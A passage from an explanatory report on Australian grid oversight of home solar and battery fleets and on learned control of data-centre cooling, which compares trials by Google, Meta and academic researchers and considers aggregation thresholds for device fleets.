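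The AEMC went further in December 2024 with a rule that lets aggregated devices bid and receive dispatch instructions like a power station. AEMC's *National Electricity Amendment (Integrating price-responsive resources into the NEM) Rule 2024* (2024) set a start date of 23 May 2027. Joining is voluntary, and a fleet that joins can be in one of three modes:

- **Active:** the aggregator bids, and the fleet has to follow AEMO's instructions.
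- **Inactive:** the aggregator still submits energy bids, but the fleet doesn't have to follow energy instructions.
- **Hibernated:** the fleet leaves energy dispatch for between 30 days and 18 months without giving up its registration.

The inactive and hibernated modes make the scheme less risky for aggregators, whose fleets include household consumption they can't control. Suppose 1,000 home batteries discharge 5 MW while their houses use 1 MW, so the grid receives 4 MW. If the houses use 2 MW on a hot evening and the batteries are already at full power, the grid receives only 3 MW and the fleet misses its target. Metering the batteries separately would remove most of this problem. Another reform, Flexible Trading Arrangements, may make this easier.

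In April 2026 AEMO paused work on the scheme, and in August it asked the AEMC to delay the full start by up to two and a half years. Letting fleets switch between modes turned out to complicate the dispatch program and other core systems. AEMO also had to replace old platforms that couldn't handle the expected number of homes. It listed 13 other reform projects under way, many of which need the same specialists.

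AEMO now proposes three stages. A small trial would begin in the second half of 2027, using existing systems and including a few household VPPs. A larger trial in 2028 would add software for managing fleets of many homes. The third stage, starting between July and November 2029, would introduce the three modes and payments from an incentive fund of up to $50 million. Until then, every fleet in the trials would be in active mode, but AEMO proposes not to take enforcement action against fleets that miss their targets in the first stage.

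Trials are a sensible way to start, given how inaccurate VPP forecasts were in AEMO's earlier demonstrations. But Australians are buying home batteries so quickly that the amount of equipment grid operators can't see could grow a lot before 2029.

A voluntary scheme also misses any aggregator that prefers to keep its plans private, so the review of wholesale market settings recommended a mandatory one. According to AEMC's *Minimum system load governance and market arrangements* (2026), AEMO is designing rules for "materially" price-responsive equipment and planned to advise ministers in the last quarter of 2026. How much the rules cover will depend on how "materially" is defined. A threshold for each site would miss nearly every 5 kW home battery, while a threshold for each controller would include a company that runs 50,000 of them. AEMO is also considering whether the duties should apply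 all the time or only when the grid is under stress.

### Why very low demand is dangerous

On 31 December 2023, rooftop solar produced 101.7% of the electricity South Australians were using. Operational demand, which is roughly consumption minus rooftop solar, fell to −26 MW at 1.30 p.m., and the state exported the surplus to its neighbours.

The surplus is a problem because the grid still relies on large rotating generators to control voltage and slow down changes in frequency. These machines can't run below a minimum output. If a state needs four of them and each must produce at least 60 MW, consumers and export lines together have to take at least 240 MW from them. When rooftop solar leaves less than that for them to supply, AEMO has to choose between running too few of these generators and having too much electricity.

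AEMO also has to allow for sudden faults. If a large customer or an export line disconnects, supply exceeds demand, frequency rises and generators may trip. In the worst case, one disconnection leads to another until much of the grid is down.

AEMO uses three warning levels for minimum system load (MSL). In the table's example, the grid needs at least 400 MW of demand to stay secure, and the largest single loss of demand AEMO has to prepare for is 150 MW.

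| Level | Demand in the example | What AEMO does |
|---|---|---|
| MSL1 | Below 700 MW | Warns the market, up to a week ahead |
| MSL2 | Below 550 MW | Acts so that the grid could recover within 30 minutes of a fault |
| MSL3 | Below 400 MW | Instructs network companies to raise demand |

The real thresholds change with power-line outages, the state's capacity to export and which generators are running. By early 2026 AEMO had declared these conditions only in South Australia and Victoria.

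### From a warning to an inverter

An emergency backstop is the last step in a longer procedure:

1. AEMO publishes a warning. Battery owners can respond by leaving room to charge, and the owners of generators that the grid doesn't need can shut them down.
2. If demand is still too low, AEMO can bring power lines back early from maintenance, shut down non-essential generators and have large batteries charge.
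3. At MSL3, AEMO instructs network companies to keep demand above a set level. They can turn on water heaters, charge their own batteries and cut the output of larger solar plants that they control directly.
4. If that isn't enough, the network companies signal rooftop inverters to export less or stop generating.
5. When the emergency ends, the companies remove the limit and the inverters start up again.

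Stopping generation has a bigger effect than stopping exports. If a house uses 1 kW while its panels produce 5 kW, it exports 4 kW. An export limit of zero removes those 4 kW from the grid and lets the house keep using its own solar power. Turning the panels off also makes the house draw 1 kW from the grid, for a total change of 5 kW.

In most internet-based schemes, the signal passes through a server run by the inverter's manufacturer or another technology company. AEMO's *Learnings from industry implementation of emergency backstop mechanisms for distributed resources* (2025) found delays of one to three hours at four manufacturers, and some devices took up to six hours. AEMO wants a response within about an hour. No regulation required the manufacturers to keep these servers reliable, although the grid had come to depend on them in emergencies.

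If too few inverters respond, a network company may be able to raise the voltage on its local wires. Inverters are built to reduce their output or disconnect when voltage gets too high, so this also works on old systems and those without an internet connection. The company has to make sure the higher voltage won't damage customers' equipment. The last option is to disconnect whole lines that are sending power back to the grid, which blacks out everyone on them.

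### South Australia's experience

Since September 2020, South Australia has required new solar systems to have a way to be disconnected remotely. Each owner appoints a "relevant agent", a company that can turn the system off and on. The state first used the scheme on 14 March 2021, when home batteries were charging less than forecast.

Remote switching faced a harder test in November 2022, when a storm brought down a transmission tower and cut the state off from the rest of the NEM for a week. Agents turned off solar systems on 13 and 17 November, and on the 17th SA Power Networks, the local network company, also raised voltages. AEMO calls raising voltages "crucial" to keeping the state's grid secure on two occasions, so the remote switches alone were not enough.

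Since then, many new systems have moved to flexible exports. SA Power Networks used the adjustable limits on these systems in an emergency on 15 February 2024, from 12.34 to 2.14 p.m. AEMO sorted the sites into those that reduced their exports, those that correctly went to their fallback limit, those that were not exporting and those with no clear response. The success rate is harder to measure because nobody can tell whether the switch works at a site that wasn't exporting.

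SA Power Networks ran a large test of switching off customers' solar systems in August 2024 and now tests every year. *Like a fire drill for the grid* (Parkinson, 2026) reported on plans for the latest test. The company's notice, *Have you noticed a short disruption to your solar today?*, describes a test on about 100,000 customers, spread over a day. Each system's output drops to zero for less than an hour, and the average customer loses about 1.5 kWh. The company then follows up on systems that responded or reconnected too slowly.

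### How many inverters respond

Only SA Power Networks and Synergy, the Western Australian utility, had tested a backstop on a large scale by June 2025. In both places, 70% to 85% of correctly installed systems responded. AEMO doesn't know why each of the others failed to respond. The two companies suggest possible causes, including customers changing internet provider, changes to the equipment after installation, updates to firmware or to a manufacturer's remote software, and servers that couldn't handle so many devices at once.

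Many systems are never tested because the installer didn't set them up properly. In several schemes, only 30% to 50% of systems were correctly installed at first, rising to 70% to 80% after two or three years. Even at the later rate, if 70% to 85% of correctly installed systems respond, the overall response is between about half (0.7 × 0.7) and 68% (0.8 × 0.85) of the systems that should respond. If all the systems that should respond are producing 1,000 MW, AEMO can expect to remove about 500 to 680 MW. Older systems that the rules exempt aren't included in the 1,000 MW and keep generating.

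| State | New systems covered from | How the signal arrives | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia | September 2020 | Through an agent, or from the network's server | Used in emergencies and tested every year |
| Queensland | February 2023, for inverters of 10 kVA or more | Through a signalling device wired to the inverter | No large-scale test by June 2025 |
| Victoria | October 2024, for systems up to 200 kVA | Over the internet | 70–80% correctly installed by June 2025, but no large-scale test |
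| New South Wales | November 2026, phased in by postcode | Over the internet | A test at each installation |

Victoria reached 70–80% in nine months. Its network companies had learned from South Australia's, and the industry and the state government worked hard to fix installations. According to *VIC Emergency Backstop* (Chew, 2025), a presentation for the Victorian network company AusNet, about a third of detached homes in Australia have rooftop solar. Even a small percentage of bad installations therefore adds up to a lot of power.

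Queensland's signalling device triggers a standard mode that disconnects the inverter. AEMO expects this to be faster, more reliable and more secure than an internet connection, but an installer can still wire it wrongly. RenewEconomy reports that AEMO wants Queensland to extend its scheme to all rooftop systems.

New South Wales started last. AEMO (2024) had called for urgent action to equip all new systems, and energy ministers had agreed to have backstops in place by the end of 2025. In most submissions to the state's consultation, respondents preferred a longer rollout with better compliance, according to NSW Government's *NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism and CER Installer Portal Consultation Report* (2025). Installers must register each new system and check that it can reach the network company's server, but existing systems are exempt. Endeavour Energy's *Solar retailers register all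 new and upgrading systems up to 200 kW* explains that a site without reliable internet gets a fixed export limit of 1.5 kW until it has a connection.

The installation test should prevent the early failures seen elsewhere. It won't catch failures caused by a customer changing internet provider a year later, so New South Wales will need regular drills too.

### Raising demand before the backstop

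The AEMC is considering two rule changes that could reduce the need for backstops. The Reliability Panel, which advises it on standards, wants the wholesale price to drop to the legal minimum of −$1,000 per MWh whenever a region reaches MSL3. Generators would then pay $1,000 for each MWh they produced, and batteries would earn $1,000 for each MWh they took in. The Clean Energy Council, an industry association, proposes a new reserve service that would pay batteries and other flexible customers to be ready to consume more. The service would probably be booked several hours ahead.

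AEMO (2026) agrees with the Panel that prices should be very low in such an emergency. But it wants the minimum price to apply only once its instructions cause companies to turn down solar systems or other small devices, just as the maximum price applies when it orders power cuts rather than when it declares a shortage. It also points out that price limits let a battery earn at most $1,000 per MWh by charging, but up to $23,300 per MW for an hour of standing ready to lower frequency. Its owner may therefore keep it idle when the grid needs it to charge.

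A low wholesale price also won't reach most households with solar panels, as some critics told the Panel. It would work mainly through large batteries. AEMO expects large batteries to help a lot, along with home batteries, data centres and a new offer of at least three free hours of electricity in the middle of the day. It therefore wants to postpone any decision on the Clean Energy Council's reserve service, which would take until at least the end of the decade to build.

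The forecasts are too uncertain to justify an expensive market yet. For the years to 2031, AEMO projects that MSL3 would persist after its own control-room actions on 0 to 135 days a year in South Australia and 0 to 53 in Victoria.

AEMO is less convincing when it argues that its warning system should stay out of the National Electricity Rules because the procedures are new and need to keep changing. The Panel is concerned about accountability, and the rules could require AEMO to define its warnings and report on its actions without fixing the thresholds. The national rules don't currently explicitly require network companies to run a backstop, and each state measures performance differently. The AEMC (2026) planned to publish its draft decision by 3 December 2026, though AEMO had suggested extending the deadline until new forecasts were ready.

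### Germany limits consumption as well

Australian backstops mainly limit the power a home sends to the grid, while German network companies can also limit the power some devices draw from it. Since January 2024, section 14a of the Energy Industry Act has required new car chargers, heat pumps, air conditioners and batteries that can draw more than 4.2 kW to be controllable. When a local line is overloaded, the network company may temporarily reduce the power such a device draws, without affecting the rest of the house. It generally has to leave the device at least 4.2 kW, so an 11 kW car charger could still charge at a little over a third of its full speed.

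In return, the owner pays lower network charges every year, whether or not the company ever intervenes, and the company can't refuse or delay the connection because the local grid is full. Australian solar owners generally aren't paid for having a backstop, although flexible exports often let them sell more than the old fixed limits did.

A German law of February 2025 limits most new small solar systems to exporting 60% of their rated power until they have a smart meter and a working control unit. A 10 kW system could export 6 kW in the meantime. The same system in New South Wales could export only 1.5 kW without a reliable internet connection, which gives its owner a much stronger reason to fix the connection.

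### Consent, lost income and security

Households objected to the backstop from the start. When AEMO proposed powers over rooftop solar in 2020, most of the submissions it received were about those powers, according to Renew Economy's *Why AEMO wants the power to cut off your rooftop solar*. People had paid for the panels themselves, and anyone who wants to connect a new system now has to accept the backstop.

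The main reply is that without a backstop, the network company might have to black out whole streets, including homes without panels. *NSW Emergency Backstop Project Update 1 August 25* (2025) predicts that the backstop will be used once or twice a year, and argues that it prevents uncontrolled outages that would keep solar systems off for much longer. NSW Government's *Emergency Backstop Mechanism* says network companies may use it only when AEMO instructs them to.

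At that frequency, the lost income is trivial. A South Australian customer loses 1.5 kWh in the annual test, worth perhaps 60 cents if the household has to buy it back at 40 cents per kWh. A real emergency can last longer, and a 5 kW system that is off for two sunny hours could lose 10 kWh, or $4. But if that happened on 135 days a year, the owner would lose $540 and have a good case for compensation. Also, only people with newer systems would bear these losses.

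AEMO can already pay some providers. In 2026 it invited offers from any company that could measurably raise demand on the grid, and the AEMC says this could include coordinated cuts to rooftop solar. An aggregator could then be paid for the same cuts that other households make without payment under the backstop.

Security is a harder problem. Anyone who broke into a server that controls 100,000 systems of 5 kW each could remove up to 500 MW of supply at midday, two-thirds of what the grid lost in the Kogan Creek trip. They could also switch that supply off and on repeatedly. In South Australia, blocking the server for long enough could have a similar effect without a false command, because an inverter that loses contact lowers its own export limit.

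Manufacturers already update and control many of these inverters over the internet, so the weakness would exist without the backstop. But the backstop increases the risk because it requires every new system to connect, including those whose owners would have left them offline, and gives more companies remote access to inverters. Queensland's signalling devices avoid much of this risk because the command doesn't depend on the household's internet connection or the manufacturer's server.

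### Whether a backstop overrides the software

A backstop overrides what an inverter sends to the grid, but not the program that controls a fleet. Suppose an aggregator has sold 50 MW of reserve from home batteries, which would have to export power if frequency fell. The network company then sets those homes' export limit to zero because demand is too low. The batteries can no longer deliver most of the reserve, but the aggregator's program will keep selling it unless it takes the new limit into account. The network company may therefore have created a shortage of reserve that AEMO doesn't know about.

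Turning off solar panels also can only reduce supply, so it would be useless if a faulty program made 100,000 cars start charging during the evening peak. Germany's limit on car chargers would help, though the cars could still draw 4.2 kW each, or 420 MW in total.

In some schemes the override signal has to pass through the company whose equipment it is meant to control, which may be an agent, manufacturer or aggregator. If that company's server is down or badly programmed, the override fails too. AGL alone was coordinating 1.25 GW of decentralised equipment by mid-2024, according to its *NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism and Consumer Energy Resources Installer Portal* (2025).

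The delayed dispatch scheme comes closer to controlling the software, because an aggregator in active mode has to make its program follow AEMO's targets in both directions. But the aggregator can leave active mode. An inactive fleet is exempt from AEMO's directions on energy, and a hibernated one takes no part in energy dispatch. A separate clause lets AEMO require exempt participants to take part when the grid's security is at risk, but AEMO says the rules need to clarify how that clause applies to a hibernated fleet.

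## Learned control of data-centre cooling

One company usually owns a data centre's cooling plant, chooses its software and pays if the servers overheat. Control of a home battery is more divided, since a network company can limit what the battery exports but can't change the program that runs it. By 2018, Google was letting a learned model control cooling equipment directly, and researchers have since published detailed descriptions of several methods.

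### How the plant works

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. In a common design, each row of servers draws air from a cold aisle on one side and blows it into a hot aisle on the other. Air-handling units cool the hot air with chilled water and blow it back into the cold aisle. The warmed water returns to a chiller, a large refrigerator that moves the heat into a second loop of water. Pumps send that water to cooling towers outdoors, where some of it evaporates and cools the rest. In cold weather, some plants can turn the chiller's compressor off.

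Most of Meta's data centres blow outdoor air straight through the building. They mix the air with warm exhaust when it is too cold and spray it with water when it is too hot or dry.

Sensors measure air and water temperatures, humidity, server power and the pressure difference between aisles. A controller can change fan speeds, chilled-water valves, pump flow, the target temperatures for both water loops, and the number of chillers running. It can't change the weather or the servers' workload.

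A fan's power rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed move as much air as one at full speed but use a quarter of the power (2 × ½³). Splitting the work between two chillers doesn't always save electricity. At one plant, two chillers used more than one when the building gave off about 700 kW of heat, but less when it gave off about 2,800 kW.

### Why ordinary controllers leave savings

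Each air-handling unit usually has its own PID controller, which adjusts the fan and valve according to how far a reading is from its target, how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing. These controllers work independently, so some units may do very little while others run at full capacity to compensate.

Engineers also choose cautious settings. Heat Pumping Technologies' *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems* cites supply air kept cold enough for the worst case and fans that run fast even when the servers are doing little.

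The rest of the plant runs on written rules, which can't cover every combination of weather and load. Running the cooling-tower fans faster, for example, uses more power but produces colder water, so the chillers use less. The balance that uses the least power overall changes through the day.

### Power usage effectiveness

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives a PUE of 1.09 for its large data centres in 2026, compared with an industry average of 1.56. For every 100 MW of computing, Google's large data centres therefore use another 9 MW on everything else, while the average site uses another 56 MW.

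At an efficient site, a large cut in cooling energy reduces total energy use only slightly. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, equated the 40% cut in cooling energy with a 15% cut in all non-computing energy. If the servers use 100 MW and the PUE is 1.12, the overhead is 12 MW. If cooling accounts for 4.5 MW of that, a 40% cut saves 1.8 MW, which is 15% of the overhead but only 1.6% of the site's 112 MW. If the PUE were instead 1.56 and cooling used 40 MW, the same percentage cut would save 16 MW, or about 10% of the total.

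Researchers often say that cooling takes 30% to 40% of a data centre's energy. That looks too high for an average site today, since at a PUE of 1.56 everything except computing uses 36% of the site's energy.

PUE can also improve while total consumption rises. A controller that lets the room get warmer may save cooling energy but make the small fans inside servers spin faster, and PUE counts those fans as computing equipment. Growth has a much larger effect on total consumption. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's electricity use reached a record in 2025 even as its data centres became more efficient.

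### Google's move from advice to direct control

Google began applying machine learning to its data centres in about 2014. Two years later, Evans and Gao described a system that used neural networks trained on past sensor readings to predict a site's future power usage effectiveness (PUE) under different settings. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could rule out settings likely to push either past its limit. Operators reviewed the system's recommendations and carried them out by hand.

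The operators learned some useful habits from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, which fits the cube rule for fans. But they found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. Google then gave the software direct control at several sites. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and sent its choice to the plant.

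Google described eight safeguards. The cloud program discarded actions whose results it couldn't predict with enough confidence, and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The control system at the site then checked each instruction against its own limits before any equipment moved. The cloud program and the plant stayed in constant communication.

If monitoring detected that the program had broken a limit, the plant automatically and gradually switched to a neutral state. Operators could end AI control at any time and return the plant to its ordinary rules. Google kept the program within a narrower range of settings than the plant allowed, giving up some savings for safety.

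The improvement in electricity used per unit of cooling grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attributed the gain to more training data. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, was impressed that the system had learned to use winter weather to make colder water. Google compared the results with the plant's past performance rather than with ordinary control over the same period, so changes in weather, load or equipment may explain some of the gain.

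The 2016 figure is based on a different comparison. Google published a graph of one typical day, when it turned the system on and then off, and described the saving both as "up to" 40% and as consistently 40%. So it is unclear whether direct control saved more or less than the recommendations had.

### A model learned in three hours

Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, tested a much simpler model that controlled the fans and water valves on a server floor. It predicts the next readings with a linear equation:

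x(t) = Σ Aₖ x(t − k) + Σ Bₖ u(t − k) + C d(t − 1)

Here x contains the temperatures and pressures, u the fan and valve settings, and d the conditions the controller can't change, such as server power. The sums run over the last five 30-second steps. The program learned the numbers in A, B and C from data. To reduce how many it had to learn, the researchers assumed that each reading depends only on nearby equipment and that similar parts of the room behave alike.

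For three hours, the program varied the fans and valves at random, in small steps and within a safe range. The resulting data were more useful than ordinary operating records. If a conventional controller holds the aisle at 24°C by speeding up a fan whenever the servers get hotter, the log shows the fan speed changing while the temperature stays the same. A model fitted to that log may wrongly learn that the fan has no effect. Lazic and colleagues trained another model on a week of ordinary records, 56 times as much data, and running the floor with it cost about 7% more than with the model trained on the three hours of random changes.

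Once it had a model, the program looked for a plan of settings that would keep temperatures and pressures near their targets with the least fan power and water. It carried out the first step and recalculated 30 seconds later, as battery-bidding programs do when they revise their schedules. Engineers call this model-predictive control.

### Searching for the cheapest safe action

Reinforcement learning can train a program to use less energy by rewarding it when it does. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, used it to run the chiller plants at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Neither site was a data centre, but the core algorithm is similar to the one Google used in its data centres in 2018, and the paper explains it in far more detail than accounts of the 2018 system do.

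Every five minutes, the program generated about 100,000 possible combinations of 12 settings. A group of neural networks predicted how much energy each combination would use and how it would affect 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. The networks had the same structure but different random starting values, so they tended to disagree about unfamiliar actions. The program used the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty, and kept an action only if

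μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction for a limited quantity, σ the spread, α the safety margin and u the upper limit.

Suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 8°C and α is 2, so the program adds twice the spread to each predicted temperature. One action uses 500 kW and should give 7.6°C, with a spread of 0.3°C. Another uses 520 kW and should give 7.2°C, with a spread of 0.2°C. The first scores 8.2°C and fails, while the second scores 7.6°C and passes. The program therefore uses an extra 20 kW to avoid a risk that the average prediction alone wouldn't have shown.

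Among the actions that passed, the program usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a margin for uncertainty. Occasionally it tried an action with a less certain prediction to collect new data, and it retrained the networks every day. At first, the settings tended to have little effect on the networks' predictions because the old rules had rarely changed those settings, a problem Lazic and colleagues had also found. The researchers therefore altered settings and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers would expect.

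*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the controllers at these two sites as reinforcement learning, but not the one at Google's own data centres, because it may have been a form of predictive control. The distinction makes little practical difference here, since both approaches predict the results of possible actions and search for a good action.

### Learning from records or a simulator

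Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on old records, without experimenting on the live plant. The records were 15 to 20 months of readings, taken every five minutes, from two server rooms in China that host a large video-sharing site.

The main danger in this approach is that a program may rate an untried action very highly because the records contain no evidence against it. The researchers discouraged this by penalising settings far from those in the records. They also required the program's model of the room to be consistent when run forwards and backwards in time, which helps it learn physical relationships from limited data.

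The finished controller is a neural network that turns about 80 measurements into fan and valve settings without searching through alternatives. It averages its latest output with the previous four to avoid sudden changes. The data centre's operator first let it control four air-handling units in each room, then six, and finally all 10 or 11.

Meta trained its controller in a simulator because it thought a miscalculation during experiments on a live data centre could cause problems such as a loss of power (Meta, 2022). The controller started from real past conditions, tried different airflow settings in a physics-based model of the building, and learned from those that worked best. According to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), the controller has directly set the airflow in one pilot region since 2021.

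Zhan and colleagues argue that controllers trained in simulators have rarely succeeded in real data centres. Meta's pilot is a counterexample, but its task is easier because its controller chooses an airflow setting, while the controller in China coordinates up to 22 fan and valve settings.

### What the trials measured

| Trial | Site | Duration | Comparison | Saving | Safety or comfort limits |
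|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and Gao | A Google data centre | One day shown | System turned off | 40% of cooling energy | No count given |
| Gamble and Gao | Several Google data centres | About nine months | Past performance | 12%, rising to about 30%, per unit of cooling | No count given |
| Lazic and colleagues | A large data centre | About one day per test | A week of PID control | 6% to 9% of server-floor cooling cost | Usually close to targets |
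| Luo and colleagues | Campus and mixed-use complex | Three months each | Rule-based control on alternate days | 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy | Some violations, at a rate similar to the old rules |
| Zhan and colleagues | Two server rooms in China | Over 2,000 hours in total | PID control at similar loads | 14% to 21% of air-handling energy per unit of server energy | No violations |
| Meta | One pilot region | Since 2021 | Original airflow setting | 20% of supply-fan energy and 4% of water | Temperatures stayed within limits |

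The savings can't be ranked because they cover different parts of the plant. Luo and colleagues made the fairest comparison. They alternated daily between the learned controller and the old rules, ignored the first two hours after each switch, and compared hours with similar weather and load. The old rules had also been improved before the test, which made them harder to beat.

The savings in that trial were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment was near full capacity and there was little left to optimise. An average saving may therefore overstate how much this kind of software helps the grid on a hot afternoon.

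Lazic and colleagues' program had 6% lower cooling costs than the PID controllers when it aimed for the same temperature targets, and 9% lower costs when it controlled the cold-aisle temperature directly. The PID controllers were cheaper when the water was cold and the servers were lightly loaded. The researchers said a precise estimate of the savings would need longer tests.

The savings of 20% and 21% reported from China are weaker evidence than they seem. They come from comparing about two days of learned control in one room and one day in the other, in autumn, with several hours of PID control in May. In a better test, the learned controller ran for 14 days, followed by 14 days of PID control. The learned controller managed only four units but was more efficient than PID control at every level of server load.

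Even the best result saved electricity equal to only about 1% of the servers' consumption, because the air-handling units use so little. In one room, the units' consumption fell from about 4.3% to 3.4% of the servers'. The controller also opened the water valves slightly wider, which could have shifted some of the cooling load to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in water temperature or pump speed, but did not report the chillers' energy use.

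If fan power varies with the cube of airflow, Meta could save 20% of fan energy by reducing airflow by only about 7%. Meta appears to have calculated its reported 20% saving by comparing the new airflow settings with those its old system would have chosen, rather than by alternating the two controllers.

None of these records shows that learned control is safe in general. On a testbed with 22 servers, Zhan and colleagues found that two other learning algorithms used little energy but did poorly at keeping the cold aisle below its temperature limit.

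### What operators run now

Meta was extending its controller to existing data centres in 2024 and planned to use the same method in new ones built for AI. Google's low PUE reflects efficient buildings and equipment as well as software, so the figure doesn't show how much learned control contributes or how many sites use it.

There is still little independent evidence. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) found that the algorithms had advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments, and that researchers rarely connect a model's prediction accuracy to the energy it saves. The companies' accounts show that direct control is practical, but alternating between learned and conventional control at a few working data centres would measure its value much better.

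### Computing that slows down for the grid

Cooling uses a small share of an efficient data centre's electricity, so reducing the servers' power use can help more when the grid is short of power. A company may be able to pause some computing for an hour, such as the training of an AI model, but not a program that is answering customers.

Coskun (2025) reports a field test of Emerald AI's software in Phoenix, Arizona. The software cut the power use of a cluster of 256 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, by 25% for three hours while maintaining the required quality of service. Users can either label the jobs that the software may slow, pause or reschedule, or let it predict which jobs are flexible. The software uses a simulator to help balance energy savings against computing performance.

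The local utility's demand peaked at 6 p.m. on 3 May 2025, the day of the test. NVIDIA (2025), which makes the chips, says that power fell over 15 minutes and later returned without exceeding its original level. The cluster therefore avoided the rebound that air conditioners can cause after a demand-response event. On its product page, NVIDIA calls the same reduction immediate. The difference matters to a grid operator that needs help within seconds.

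A later British trial at a site run by the cloud company Nebius tested a faster response. National Grid, which owns the transmission network in England and Wales, and EPRI, an electricity research institute, set more than 200 power targets for a computing cluster. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* reports that the cluster met all of them and, in an emergency test, cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. That would be too slow for the Australian reserves that must respond within one or six seconds, but fast enough for the slower ones.

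The trial is stronger evidence than a test in which the supplier chooses the targets. But the software ran simulated workloads, which National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* describes as dozens of realistic AI jobs, so the trial doesn't show how many paying customers would accept a delay. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the result, because it says flexible data centres can connect to the grid sooner.

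The Phoenix test was tiny in grid terms. If each GPU and its share of the server used 1 kW, the test cut power use by about 64 kW, roughly what 13 home batteries can supply. EPRI's programme has ten demonstration sites, some of which will also test flexible cooling, according to Latitude Media's *Nvidia and Oracle tapped this startup to flex a Phoenix data center*.

At full scale, the software could create a new risk. If ten sites of 1,000 MW each cut their power by 30% because of the same faulty command, the grid would lose 3,000 MW of demand in 40 seconds. ERCOT is already worried about losing roughly that much demand when large computing loads disconnect during a grid fault.

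### Why cooling is forgiving

Temperature in a server room changes slowly enough for a controller to correct small mistakes, whereas a controller has only seconds to respond to the change in grid frequency after the loss of a large generator. Suppose a server room gives off 600 kW of heat, and it takes 25 megajoules to warm the room and its equipment by 1°C. If a bad setting leaves the cooling 10% short, the surplus heat is 60 kW and the room takes about seven minutes to warm by one degree, so a program that acts every five minutes can respond. But if all cooling stops, the room warms by a degree every 42 seconds, so the plant still needs fast conventional protection.

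In a data centre, a single owner also gets the savings and pays for most of the damage if something goes wrong. Using less energy for cooling rarely harms anyone else. A battery's owner, by contrast, may earn more when a bidding program raises the price everyone pays.

The limits are also easier to define, though not always easy. The data centre in China had to keep its cold aisles below 25°C, which a sensor can check, whereas no sensor can measure whether the price in a market bid is competitive. Luo and colleagues had to work with 59 limits on the program's actions as well as the 24 on its results. Sometimes the limits conflicted so that no action was allowed, and the researchers had to ask the building's managers which ones really mattered. Sensors also drift over time, so a reading may be within the limit when the true temperature is not.

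Finally, the old cooling controller remains available. Luo and colleagues switched back to it every other day for three months, so they knew the fallback worked. Battery owners would probably find it harder to go back to trading by hand. An owner could alternate two bidding programs on one battery to see which earned more, but this wouldn't show how prices would change if every battery used the better one.

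Random exploration is also harder to justify on a shared grid, where other people would bear some of the risk. Google's second check at the site would be easier to use on the grid. At Hornsdale, for example, a separate controller could have rejected the wrong droop setting.

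## Whether control grows by aggregation or by explicit permission

Google first had operators carry out its software's recommendations by hand, then decided to let the software run some of its cooling plants directly. Home batteries can come under one program's control without a comparable decision. A household buys a battery, the network company checks that the local wires can take it, and the owner accepts an aggregator's terms in an app. With 100,000 batteries of 5 kW each, the program controls 500 MW, as much as a large generating unit, and nobody involved in approving any of the batteries has to consider the total.

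A faulty command could have twice that effect, because a battery that switches from discharging at 5 kW to charging at 5 kW changes the balance by 10 kW. On a 50 Hz grid with 100,000 megawatt-seconds of rotating energy, one battery switching this way has no measurable effect. If all 100,000 batteries switch at once, frequency starts to fall by 0.25 Hz per second and, without correction, would reach 49 Hz in four seconds.

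This arithmetic shows only that a dangerous total is possible. The aggregation argument also needs evidence that regulators looked at the devices one at a time, that one company or program can control them together, and that nobody reviewed the total.

### How the law measures size

In Australia, AEMO's *Exemption from registering as a Generator in the NEM* says the owner of a generator or battery doesn't have to register if its nameplate rating (the maximum output the manufacturer specifies) is less than 5 MW. AEMO's *Guide to Generator Exemptions and Classification of Generating Units* (2022), a draft update, applies this limit at each connection point. AEMO's reason is that most systems below 5 MW are unlikely to worsen the supply to other customers. That is reasonable for one site, but 100,000 home batteries of 5 kW each would total 500 MW, and each would still fall below the limit at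 its own connection point.

AEMO is stricter with larger batteries. Other generators below 30 MW can apply for an exemption, but a battery system of 5 MW or more can't get one on grounds of size. AEMO explains that batteries are hard to forecast and can reverse almost instantly, so a 5 MW battery can cause a 10 MW swing. A thousand home batteries under one command could cause the same swing without any site reaching the limit. An aggregator must register to sell directly into the wholesale market, but that requirement depends on what it sells rather than on how much power it can switch.

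At least one of these thresholds was kept deliberately. According to AEMC's *Generator registrations and connections*, the commission reviewed the 30 MW size at which generators normally have to follow dispatch, and chose to keep it. That decision concerned the size of a generator, not how much capacity a single controller operates.

The expert panel that reviewed Australia's wholesale market settings proposed basing obligations on how much capacity an aggregator controls instead. Ashurst's *What's in the NEM Wholesale Market Settings Review Final Report*, a law firm's summary, describes the panel's concern about "hidden participants", which respond to prices but which AEMO can't see. According to another law firm's summary, Mallesons' *NEM Review final report released*, an aggregator with more than 30 MW of household devices under remote automatic control (about 6,000 batteries of 5 kW)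 would have to submit bids but not follow dispatch. One with less than 30 MW would send AEMO quarterly reports. An aggregator with more than 5 MW of small batteries that don't share a site with any consumption would have to both submit bids and follow dispatch.

Energy ministers, except Queensland's, agreed in principle in December 2025. AEMO's *Market Visibility Framework (MVF) consultation* (2026) schedules its final recommendations for December 2026. The panel wanted the rules fully working by 2030.

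### Britain's two thresholds

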